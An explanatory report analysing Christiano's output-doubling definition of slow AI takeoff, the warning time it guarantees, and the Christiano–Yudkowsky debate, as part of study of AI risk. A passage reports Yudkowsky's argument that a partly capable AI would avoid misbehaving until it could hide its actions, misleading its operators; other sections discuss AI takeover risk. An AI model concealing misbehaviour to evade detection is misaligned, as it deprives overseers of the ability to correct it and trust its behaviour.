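# Slow takeoff defined by output doubling times, and the warning it guarantees

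## Slow takeoff defined by how fast world output doubles

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who study these risks have argued for years over whether takeoff will be fast or slow, often without agreeing on what either word means. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

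### World output and doubling times

World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services that the world produces in a year. The World Bank estimates that it was about $180 trillion in 2025, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. It grew by an average of 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2025, though it fell by 2.8% in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose by 6.5% the year after. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

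Because growth compounds, output growing at a steady rate doubles in a fixed number of years, called the doubling time. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 3.4% this is about 21 years, and world output almost exactly doubled between 2000 and 2021.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after four years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.13 |
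| 9% | 8 years | 1.41 |
| 19% | 4 years | 2.01 |
| 41% | 2 years | 3.95 |
| 100% | 1 year | 16 |

To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow, on average, about six times as fast as it does now. Growth could vary from year to year, because a doubling depends only on where output starts and ends. For example, growth of 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in successive years multiplies output by 2.05, which is a four-year doubling. If growth in the last year is 30% instead, output is multiplied by 1.97, which falls just short.

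### Takeoff sorted by duration

Before Christiano's proposal, people usually described a takeoff by how long it lasts. In the best-known scheme, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff begins when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence and ends when machines are radically superintelligent, meaning far beyond people at nearly all intellectual work. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration limits how people can respond, since a government can write and revise laws over decades but can do very little in an afternoon.

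In Bostrom's model of takeoff speed, the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise once machines reached human level, first because investors would take notice and then because the machines would do much of the work themselves. Bostrom also thought the difficulty would probably fall, and therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and a slow one possible. The guide disputes this argument, most of all the assumption that human-level AI would soon either improve explosively or take over most of the work of improving itself.

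The Global Priorities Project, a research group, drew the lines differently, counting a takeoff of months, weeks or days as fast and one of years or decades as slow. Takeoffs of six months and two years are both moderate in Bostrom's scheme, but in the Project's scheme the first is fast and the second is slow.

People could fix that by agreeing on the boundaries. The start and end points are a worse problem. AI systems pass human performance at different tasks in different years, so "human level" has no single arrival date, and it is no easier to say when a machine has become *radically* superintelligent. Two people can therefore watch the same events and disagree about whether a takeoff has started. The Global Priorities Project offered an alternative end point that is at least checkable, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling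 before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts of whether past growth ever broke Christiano's rule, also calls the criteria for a takeoff having happened generally ambiguous.

### The output definition

Christiano's test uses only world output, so it needs no judgement about intelligence. Let Y(t) be world output at time t, expressed as a yearly rate. The first one-year doubling begins at T, the earliest time for which Y(T + 1) is at least twice Y(T). Takeoff is slow if output at least doubles over some four-year interval that ends by T. Otherwise, takeoff is fast.

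The requirement that the four years be over by T is easy to miss, but without it any one-year doubling would pass the test, provided that output was not shrinking beforehand. Suppose output grows at 3% a year and then doubles in a single year. Starting from 100, it goes to 103, 106 and 109, and then to 219. Output has more than doubled over those four years, but only because the last of them contains the whole jump. The four-year interval begins first, so a casual reader could say that the four-year doubling came "before" the one-year doubling. A commenter under Christiano's post first read the definition this way, as something true of every growing economy, and then worked out that Christiano must have meant two intervals that do not overlap. On that reading the example fails the test, as it should, because output grew by only 13% in the four years before the jump.

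AI Impacts applied the same strict reading to doublings of any length, so that whenever output doubles in n years, it should have completed a doubling in 4n years or less before those n years began. Christiano's original wording also extends the rule to other lengths, predicting an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on.

One of these clauses can hold while the other fails. Suppose growth jumps from 3% to 41% a year, stays there for four years and then rises to 100%. Output grew by only 27% in the eight years before the jump, so no eight-year doubling came before the first two-year doubling, and that clause fails. The four-year clause holds, because output nearly quadruples during the four years at 41%, before it first doubles in a single year. Now suppose instead that growth climbs gently to 15% a year, stays there for a decade and then leaps to 100%. Output quadruples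 in that decade, which nobody could overlook. Yet four years at 15% multiply output by only 1.75, so no four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, and takeoff counts as fast. The second case is contrived, but it shows that a takeoff can be fast in this sense and still come with warning. People usually mean the four-year clause when they cite the definition, and "the output definition" below refers to it alone.

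### What the definition was for

Christiano chose output as a barometer for the effects of extremely powerful AI, not because economic growth is the main thing at stake. Such AI would have many consequences, including large military advantages, and Christiano reasoned that much faster growth would be one of the simpler ones to observe. The definition also reflected Christiano's expectation that AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by, say, 50% a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI powerful enough to make it grow by 100%.

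Christiano contrasted slow takeoff with a picture in which weaker systems matter little until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In that picture, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and whoever builds AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

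The disagreement Christiano wanted to capture is mostly about the time before the most powerful systems exist. If the output definition is met, AI will have visibly changed the world before those systems arrive, and governments and companies will have had some chance to test safety methods on weaker systems and argue about rules. If it is not met, the most powerful systems may arrive while the world still looks fairly ordinary. A safety plan that relies on alarmed governments, or on large amounts of useful work from earlier AI systems, could make sense in the first case but be useless in the second.

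The test separates people who hold these different pictures, which is a point in its favour. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the 2018 essay in a published exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that takeoff will be abrupt, had many complaints about the essay's wording. But he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system within days may count as that one-year doubling.

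The drawback of using output is that it measures AI's effect on the economy rather than what AI can do. A very capable system that its developer keeps in the laboratory adds almost nothing to world output. Much of the later dispute is about how large the gap between capability and output can get.

### The trouble with "slow"

Christiano warned that a slow takeoff might take only a few years, with the world changing so quickly that people could easily fail to cope unless they had prepared. In Bostrom's scheme, a takeoff of that length is moderate. The name "slow takeoff" has caused more confusion than the definition, because most people who hear it picture capable robots being around for decades while institutions adapt.

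Scott Alexander, in the essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at the scale of a millimetre but too steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considers "slow" a misnomer for the takeoff it describes. Davidson forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within one more year.

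Christiano also said that a slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact from AI, *sooner*. This is true if the date of superintelligence is held fixed. If two worlds reach superintelligence in the same year, the one with a slow takeoff has had bigger effects by the year before. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because that date is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they expect the large effects later too, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence. On the graph that Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

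In a 2024 post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong user Raemon took nearly the opposite view, weakly expecting a smoother takeoff to need less calendar time on average. Raemon argued that if AI systems are useful at every stage of their development, people will use them at every stage to build better AI. An abrupt takeoff would tend to mean that nobody had seriously applied AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon had for years taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that needs more calendar time, and blamed the confusion partly on the coincidence that Christiano expected both a later arrival of powerful AI and a smoother approach to it.

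The output definition does not settle which of them is right, because it compares two doublings and contains no date. A slow takeoff could begin next year or in 2090. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" as "far off" and plan accordingly, which seems a fair concern, since the word means that in ordinary speech. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and would also have accepted "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. Raemon thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" would work too, but expected people to find them too long.

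"Smooth" is a better term, but a takeoff can be smooth in its capabilities and still fast by Christiano's output definition. Suppose a superhuman system takes three times as much computing power as the first system able to transform the economy, and developers triple their computing power in a year. Capabilities can then rise without a jump, but getting from the first system to the superhuman one still takes only a year, far too little time for the first system to spread through the economy and double its output. For this reason, and because the older literature uses the terms, the rest of this report uses "slow" and "fast" in Christiano's sense.

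How reassuring a slow takeoff is depends on two lengths of time that the definition does not state outright. The first is the minimum length of the interim in any takeoff that passes the test. The interim is the time between output's first visible departure from its usual growth and its first one-year doubling. The second is the length of the stage after that doubling, when further doublings might take months or weeks. If the most dangerous systems appear in that stage, a takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still leave people very little time when they need it most.

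## The shortest warning the definition allows

World output growing at 3% a year never doubles in four years, so any slow takeoff, by Christiano's definition, must include a visible speed-up before the first one-year doubling begins. The minimum time from the start of the speed-up to the end of that doubling is about 22 months if growth never falls back once it has risen, and about one year if it can. The calculations in this section are this report's own, based on Christiano's definition.

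Growth is easier to work with when measured in doublings per year. A yearly growth rate of g is log₂(1 + g) doublings a year, so 3% is about 0.043, 19% is about 0.25, 41% is about 0.5 and 100% is exactly 1. Unlike percentages, doublings can be added across years, so output doubles over an interval if the doublings in it add up to 1. A four-year doubling needs an average of 0.25 doublings a year, and a one-year doubling needs an average of 1.

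### If growth never falls

Suppose output stays on its 3% trend for as long as the definition allows, then grows faster, and its growth rate never drops afterwards. Years on trend count towards the four-year doubling, but four years at 3% produce only 0.17 of a doubling. Faster growth has to supply most of the doubling, and the faster it is, the later it can start.

There is a limit to how fast it can be. Once growth reaches one doubling a year and stays there, a one-year doubling has begun, and the four-year doubling has to be over by then. Until it is over, growth must stay just under 100% a year. If s is the number of years of fast growth inside the four-year interval, then

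0.0426 × (4 − s) + 1 × s = 1,

which gives s = 0.87 years, or a little over ten months. The one-year doubling can start at once and takes another twelve months. The interim is therefore about 10 months to the start of the one-year doubling and 22 months to its end.

| Year | Growth during the year | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 3% | 109 |
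| 4 | 83% | 200 |
| 5 | 100% | 400 |

On this path, output rises above its trend about seven weeks into year 4. It doubles over years 1 to 4 and doubles again in year 5, so the takeoff counts as slow. But the path closely resembles the picture Christiano was arguing against, because growth jumps from 3% to almost 100% without a period of around 30% growth. Economic statistics are published late, so the first annual figure to show the change might appear after the one-year doubling had begun.

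The result depends very little on the starting trend. With 5% growth beforehand, the stretch of fast growth before the one-year doubling lasts nine months instead of ten, and with no growth beforehand it lasts twelve.

### If growth can stall

The ceiling of 100% a year applies only if growth never slows. If growth can surge and then stall, it can be much faster during the surge, as long as the stall keeps output from doubling in any one-year period that includes the surge.

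In an extreme case, output grows at 3% a year for almost four years, from 100 to about 112.5, and then jumps by 78% in a few days to 200, completing a four-year doubling. It barely grows over the next year, so output doesn't double in any one-year interval that includes the first jump. At the end of that year, a second jump takes output to 400. The first one-year doubling therefore runs from just after the first jump to the second. The interim is one year if counted to the end of that doubling, and practically nothing if counted to its start.

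The warning cannot be shorter than about a year, however abrupt the final event is. If an AI consumed the solar system within days, as in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the first one-year interval over which output doubles would start about a year before the AI acted. For the takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling would have to be over by then.

Nobody expects output to move like this, but a less extreme case is easier to imagine, in which a war, a chip shortage or a government ban interrupts a burst of growth. If growth during the burst was faster than 100% a year, the interruption could make the interim shorter than the 22 months above.

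### The eight-before-two clause

The path in the table fails Christiano's other clause, which requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The path's first two-year doubling begins about a month into year 3 and ends about a month into year 5. Before it begins, the economy has grown at only 3% a year, which is too slow to double output in eight years.

To find the shortest interim that satisfies both clauses, assume again that growth never falls. Every one-year doubling sits inside a two-year interval over which output also doubles. The first two-year doubling must therefore begin at least a year before the first one-year doubling does, and at least two years before that one-year doubling ends. The eight-year doubling must already be complete when the two-year doubling begins. Until then growth cannot exceed 0.5 doublings a year, or 41%, since a higher rate that never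 fell would already have started a two-year doubling. For s years of growth at 41%,

0.0426 × (8 − s) + 0.5 × s = 1,

so s is 1.44 years. Adding two years gives an interim of 3.4 years to the end of the one-year doubling.

On the path that achieves this, the economy grows by 41% a year for the whole 3.4 years, more than tripling, and then output jumps overnight. If growth instead rises to 100% a year, the one-year doubling takes longer to finish and the interim lasts about 4.4 years. Either way, the second clause adds more than a year and a half to the minimum. It also requires the economy to spend a long time growing at a rate that is extraordinary but well short of 100% a year.

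| What must hold | Shortest interim to the start of the one-year doubling | Shortest interim to its end |
|---|---|---|
| Four-before-one; growth can fall | almost none | 1 year |
| Four-before-one; growth never falls | 10 months | 22 months |
| Both clauses; growth can fall | 1 year | 2 years |
| Both clauses; growth never falls | 2.4 years | 3.4 years |

People usually quote only the first clause, which gives the weaker guarantee. In 2025, 221 forecasters gave the four-before-one clause a 57% chance of holding, on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). For the second clause, 45 forecasters gave 61% on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). But as titled, the second question is only about which doubling finishes first. In an economy that grows without overnight leaps, the eight-year doubling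 always finishes first, for the same reason that the four-year clause is trivial when the intervals can overlap. The 61% is therefore weak evidence about the clause Christiano wrote.

### Longer doublings

Christiano ended the list of clauses with "etc.", and the next would be a sixteen-year doubling before the first four-year doubling. This clause adds nothing, because world output has already doubled that fast. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), the economic historian Angus Maddison put world output at $5.33 trillion in 1950 and $16.02 trillion in 1973, in 1990 dollars. That is growth of 4.9% a year, which doubles output in about 14.5 years. In the five-year estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1998), world output slightly more than doubles between 1950 and 1965. It grows even more in the series DeLong preferred, which adds an allowance for new kinds of goods.

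The general rule that AI Impacts tested also applies to the lengths in between, so a twelve-year doubling has to come before the first three-year doubling, for example. The postwar boom, when output doubled in 14.5 years, already satisfies the rule for every doubling that takes longer than about 3.6 years, a quarter of that time. Before a slightly shorter doubling can be completed, output has to double in less than 14.5 years, which would be a new record. Repeating the calculation for a 3.6-year doubling gives about 1.6 years of growth at 21%, and then another 3.6 years before the first one-year doubling can end. If the rule holds for every length from one year upwards, and growth never falls, the interim to the end of the one-year doubling is a little over five years.

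That is nearly three times the warning guaranteed by the four-year clause alone, which is the part usually quoted. Someone who accepts the general rule, perhaps because past growth mostly fit it, has reason to expect much more warning than someone who accepts only that clause.

### Three doublings over eight years?

One reader had a more comforting interpretation of Christiano's essay, that no doubling of output can take less than a quarter as long as the one before it. US output last doubled over 23 years, from 1998 to 2021, so under that rule at least three more doublings, over at least eight years, would have to come before doublings could take less than a year.

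The arithmetic is roughly right if one accepts the premise. A quarter of 23 years is 5.75 years, a quarter of that is 1.4 years, and a quarter of that is about four months. These add up to 7.5 years. (The reader also used American output where the definition uses the world's, but the two doubling times are close enough that this hardly matters.)

The premise wrongly assumes that each doubling starts when the last one ends, and that the next one starts now. Christiano's clauses only require that certain intervals exist, and those intervals can start years earlier, while growth is still ordinary. In the 22-month path, more than three of the four years in the "four-year doubling" are ordinary 3% growth. On the shortest path that satisfies both clauses, about six and a half of the eight years are ordinary growth too. If output left the 3% trend in December 2026, the eight-year interval would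 have begun in 2020.

Under the four-year clause alone, the first one-year doubling can end 1.9 years after the first visible change, when output has doubled a little less than twice. Doublings that take less than a year can follow immediately. The definition therefore does not imply three further doublings or eight further years.

### Minimum and typical warning

These warning times are minimums, and only a strange growth path produces them. Output has to stay on its old trend until the last possible moment, jump to the highest growth rate the definition allows, and then hold exactly that rate. If growth accelerates smoothly, the warning is longer.

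Christiano gave a simple example in a reply under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI and human work are perfect substitutes, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from about 100% of human output to about 300%. Total output more than doubles in the four years before that, because AI output rises from almost nothing to match human output, which is itself growing at its ordinary rate.

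With human output growing at 3%, total output on this path grows by about 6%, 10%, 23% and 52% in the four years before the one-year doubling. Growth of 6% might pass for a good year, since the world economy grew faster than that in 2021, but growth of 10% could not. Measured from the start of the year with 10% growth, the interim is three years to the start of the one-year doubling and four years to its end, about twice the 22-month minimum.

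Christiano's example passes the four-before-one clause but fails the eight-before-two clause. When its first two-year doubling begins, output is only about 44% higher than eight years earlier. In this model, the eight-before-two clause holds only if AI output grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year or less. The two clauses therefore require quite different speeds of AI growth, though Christiano stated them together as though they were one prediction.

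A takeoff can also fail the test and still give nearly as much notice. If AI output grows by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 3, total output grows by 4%, 7%, 16% and 42% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Output grows by a factor of only 1.84 over those four years, so the takeoff is fast, but it has only about a year less of obviously abnormal growth than the slow case. Christiano said in the same reply that the chance of a fast takeoff was perhaps 40–50%, up from 30% in 2018, but that almost all of it was in worlds close to the boundary. In those worlds, people could infer little about how much warning they would get from whether the takeoff was "slow" or "fast".

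### What the definition leaves open

The guarantee stops at the first one-year doubling. The next doubling could take a month, or a day, and takeoff would still count as slow. Extending Christiano's rule to shorter doublings, so that a one-year doubling has to come before the first three-month doubling and so on, would still allow successive doublings of three months, three weeks and six days, each a quarter as long as the last. Any number of doublings in this sequence would fit into the four months after the one-year doubling ended.

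A growth rate does not correspond to any particular level of AI capability. Fairly limited systems used everywhere could double output in four years, and so could much stronger ones that people had only begun to use. The doubling need not involve AI at all. If a war or pandemic halved world output and the economy recovered within four years, the recovery would count as a four-year doubling, and any takeoff that followed would be classed as slow.

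The same takeoff can look different when measured by something other than output. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. In her fast takeoff scenario, AI systems improve themselves to far beyond human level within months, while physical technology hardly changes until that process ends. Output growth could plausibly change little for much of that time too.

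The definition also does not guarantee any sign that AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. An economy can double in four years while all its AI systems appear to behave well, and in the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that this appearance could be misleading. Before an AI can hide its actions completely, there will be one that can hide them only partly, but it would have a reason not to misbehave yet because it would expect to get caught. Its operators might see it avoiding behaviour they disapprove of and conclude that training had worked. If Yudkowsky is right, several years of rapid growth could provide a lot of experience with AI but very little evidence about the most important failure. Christiano was more hopeful that weaker systems would give people a chance to test safety methods, but that hope depends on how the systems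 behave, which output figures do not measure.

Governments might not respond, either. Christiano had predicted that by the time extremely powerful AI arrived, probably everyone would already be "freaking out". Yudkowsky replied by pointing to Covid, an unmissable crisis that came in fairly predictable waves. He complained that rich countries did not scramble to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly secured their own doses, and that American drug regulators kept to their leisurely pace. Even someone who finds this too harsh on the pandemic response can accept the narrower point that growth of 40% or 80% a year would give governments a reason to act on AI but would not determine what they did. They might well welcome the growth, since it would bring in a lot of tax revenue.

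## The case that a four-year doubling will come first

Christiano expected a four-year doubling to happen because a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and because a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. He spends most of the 2018 essay defending this argument against reasons to think AI will be an exception.

### The continuity argument

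Suppose a developer builds an AI that can make the world economy grow by 100% a year. Somewhat earlier, that developer or a rival would have had a slightly worse system. Christiano thought the earlier system would already have transformed the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Growth of perhaps 50% a year would therefore come before growth of 100%.

The earlier system would almost certainly exist. The claim that it would be nearly as useful needs more argument, because nearly finished inventions are often useless, like a plane that almost flies. Christiano answered that developers will be trying to improve usefulness itself. When many people try to improve the same thing, it tends to improve in small steps, because whoever spots a large, easy improvement makes it at once. Sudden jumps are more likely in features that nobody is trying to improve.

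Investors would also push toward a gradual takeoff. Christiano reasoned that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of "absurd profits". A rival could also have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller military advantage, then used it to seize what the company had. One project could leap from ordinary systems to overwhelming ones only if everyone else had passed up a great deal of money and power.

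This assumes that people see powerful AI coming and spend accordingly, as Christiano expected. When he and Yudkowsky argued about the essay in 2021, one of their test cases was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano said such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers have set the standard. He expected far fewer of them in a technology on which the world was already spending heavily. He also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending only $100 billion in all the years before.

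Christiano thought the basic argument had a great record with past technologies. He counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which arises because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Christiano said that arguments for a jump in AI would be persuasive if they were anywhere near as strong as the physical argument for nuclear weapons, but that none yet was.

### Replies to the arguments for a jump

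Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are broadly similar, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If AI develops the same way, systems just short of human level could be as useless to the economy as chimpanzees are.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an April 2022 account of the debate, Scott Alexander estimates how long that step might take. Humans evolved from chimp-like ancestors in about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, went through the same stages in proportion, the step would take about a year. That would be a fast takeoff, because a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double the economy beforehand. Alexander calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, but it illustrates how takeoff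 could be fast.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, invent things or build up a culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. AI developers would look for such changes from the start. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has no sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had neglected something obvious.

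Christiano also argued that if this explanation was plausible to begin with, we can't learn much about intelligence in general from the gap between chimpanzees and humans, because evolution would have produced the gap anyway. He persuaded Alexander not to give the analogy much weight. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and replied that evolution had still shown that a small change in design can produce very general abilities.

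A reader brought up the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as other people's but who was vastly better at technical work. Christiano said the reply still applied to differences between people, but with less force, because evolution has come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. This concession matters because AI would have to go from ordinary to exceptional research ability during a takeoff.

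Some people expect a jump because they think general intelligence depends on an insight that nobody has had yet. Christiano answered that technologies have rarely developed this way, and that AI applications had depended relatively little on single insights. When a reader suggested that a better algorithm might suddenly make an intractable problem easy, Christiano said he knew of no example that had mattered much to the economy. He added that frequent examples would have changed his view a lot, and that even one would have shifted it a bit.

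Others expect a threshold of generality, beyond which a system can learn to do anything. Christiano answered that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs and lower speed to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be fairly weak. He suspected that people in 2018 could already have built a system able to learn without limit, but that it would have been too slow to be worth building.

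The argument from deployment lag is that businesses take years to adopt ordinary AI, while a very powerful AI could spread almost at once. The powerful system might therefore arrive before weaker ones had found customers and regulatory approval. Christiano replied that systems of intermediate power would take an intermediate time to deploy. This seems the least satisfying of the replies, because the output definition requires AI to be in use across much of the economy, and even a system that could spread quickly might need permission first.

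Christiano agreed that AI could improve itself in a runaway process, but thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. He expected research to speed up slightly at first, then significantly, then radically. He saw this as a continuation of the economy's long-run hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

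He also did not expect a sudden burst when AI stopped needing human help. He argued that people would be adding only modestly to the results by then, so removing them would not clear a serious bottleneck. Alexander suggests considering how many hours of human work each breakthrough needs. That number can fall gradually, and going from 0.001 hours to none makes little difference.

### The crossover argument

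Christiano's replies all rely on intermediate systems, but an intermediate system that lasts only two hours gives no useful warning. Yudkowsky complained that "before" seemed to mean five years before, when it could just as well mean five days. The best argument that the gap would last years came from Christiano in the 2021 exchange, and it is about how fast AI will be improving when it overtakes people.

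Until AI overtakes human researchers at improving AI, the humans do most of that work, so AI can't be improving much faster than they can improve it. Christiano therefore expected AI to overtake them when it was "roughly as fast as the humans". If AI takes about a year to become twice as useful under human researchers, a doubling should still take something like a year, not a week, when AI overtakes them. Anyone who expects AI to overtake them only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds has to explain why it didn't do so earlier, when a doubling took a year. Christiano said one would likewise expect human culture to overtake biological evolution when the two were equally fast, not when culture became infinitely fast.

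To see how this could work, suppose human researchers alone would double AI's capability once a year, and let r be AI's contribution to research as a multiple of theirs. Capability then grows at a rate of 1 + r doublings a year. Suppose also that r doubles whenever capability does.

| AI's contribution to research, relative to humans' | Time until capability doubles, at the current pace | Time since AI's contribution was 10% |
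|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 months | – |
| 100% | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 51 times | 1 week | 3.4 years |

On these assumptions, AI goes from speeding up research by a tenth to matching the human researchers in about two and a half years. Less than a year later, its capability is doubling every week. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and growth in the number of researchers, any of which could change the dates a lot. But the acceleration lasts for years, though it ends abruptly.

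Christiano made a similar point about "foom", a nickname for explosive self-improvement. If some system could go foom in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. That earlier system should in turn have had a predecessor that needed longer still, and so on back to systems that improve at about the speed of human research.

The argument depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to do this for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, and then one day changed their minds. A regulator or a secretive laboratory might cause such a delay. Christiano also conceded that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers permanently limited the pace of research, because the acceleration he predicted would never come.

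Christiano raised a more serious difficulty with extending the argument from research to world output, in the reply under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Very few people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. AI progress could then speed up once AI systems were doing the work of millions of people, well before they could match the billions who produce the world's output. The crossover in research might be as gradual as Christiano expected and still happen too early for a four-year doubling of output to come first.

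### A few years of warning, then a fast finish

Christiano expected a slow takeoff to give researchers and policymakers a few years of obvious warning, which they could easily waste, but he did not think it was necessarily safer than a fast one. One reader pointed out that a slow takeoff would probably involve several competing superintelligences, some of them unsafe, so the safe ones would have to be capable enough to compete with the others. Christiano agreed that neither takeoff was strictly easier to handle, because some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on influencing governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right in advance.

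Christiano's position is also compatible with an extremely fast final stage. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he described AI doing all AI research, with progress accelerating continuously through doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the first three take 21 months, and all later doublings fit into the three months after that. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but possibly only after AI had far surpassed human ability.

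Most of the progress would therefore come in the last few months, with no break in the trend. Christiano thought even a short warning was worth having. He told Yudkowsky that the last six months mattered a lot to him personally and that everything would probably be clearer by then.

### Christiano's probabilities since 2018

Christiano never treated a slow takeoff as certain.

| When | Chance of a fast takeoff, by the output definition | Chance of something much more abrupt | Source |
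|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | – | *a slow takeoff might still look fast* |
| Late 2021 | about 30% | 10–20% | Christiano's comments during the debate with Yudkowsky |
| April 2022 | about one in three | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| Early 2023 | 40–50% | below 10% | *a slow takeoff might still look fast* |

Between 2021 and 2023, Christiano came to think a fast takeoff was more likely but a very abrupt one less likely. The two changes are compatible because he was putting more weight on takeoffs that only just fail the test.

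Some of the 40–50% also reflects uncertainty about how to measure output. Christiano thought the same events could well count as a fast takeoff or a slow one, depending on how much people valued AI systems' research compared with other intellectual work. He imagined alien accountants valuing everything on Earth by its expected future benefits, and said a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by their figures.

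Forecasters on Metaculus, like Christiano, have lowered their estimate of the chance that the four-year doubling will come first. Their estimate was 69% in April 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, and 57% in 2025.

Christiano's 2026 estimates are about different events. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, while heading the Alignment Research Center. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that within six months of AI fully taking over AI research, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. That would be almost twenty times the recent pace. He thought full automation could easily be anywhere from several months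 to several years away.

Two months later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He said the risk of AI taking over in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

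These dates are much earlier than the ones Christiano had in mind when he defended a slow takeoff. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked what would follow if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025. Christiano said that if this meant a Dyson sphere, a structure for capturing a star's energy, then the prediction was probably wrong and some of its important assumptions had failed. In early 2023 he still thought the 2030s were the most likely decade for AI to transform the economy.

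If superintelligence arrived in November 2027, it would almost certainly come before a four-year doubling. World output grew only about 3% a year over the three years to November 2026, so it would have to grow about 80% in the following twelve months to complete a four-year doubling by then. Takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to raise output and growth climbed gradually during those years. But the most powerful systems would have arrived in an economy still growing at a normal rate, contrary to Christiano's 2018 prediction.

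## The case that output stays on trend until the end

Yudkowsky expects the world to end before anyone can record either a four-year or a one-year doubling. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no year of 30% or 3,000% growth, until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

Yudkowsky reached this view partly because he agrees that world output is smooth. Output is the sum of more separate things than almost any other statistic, and most of those things go through several stages of production, so speeding up one stage just moves the bottleneck to another. He thought this would keep output on trend until an AI could bypass the human economy altogether, for instance by building its own molecular machinery.

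### Clever technology and slow institutions

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour adds almost nothing, because researchers can already do it in a day and getting permission to sell the vaccine takes years. He said much the same of houses and aircraft. He also doubted that flawless translation software would increase trade or migration much, because language is only one of the barriers. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is nearly worthless on existing roads. It could work in a new city with fenced-off streets, but nobody is building one. He suggested that the company that ends the world might also be able to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

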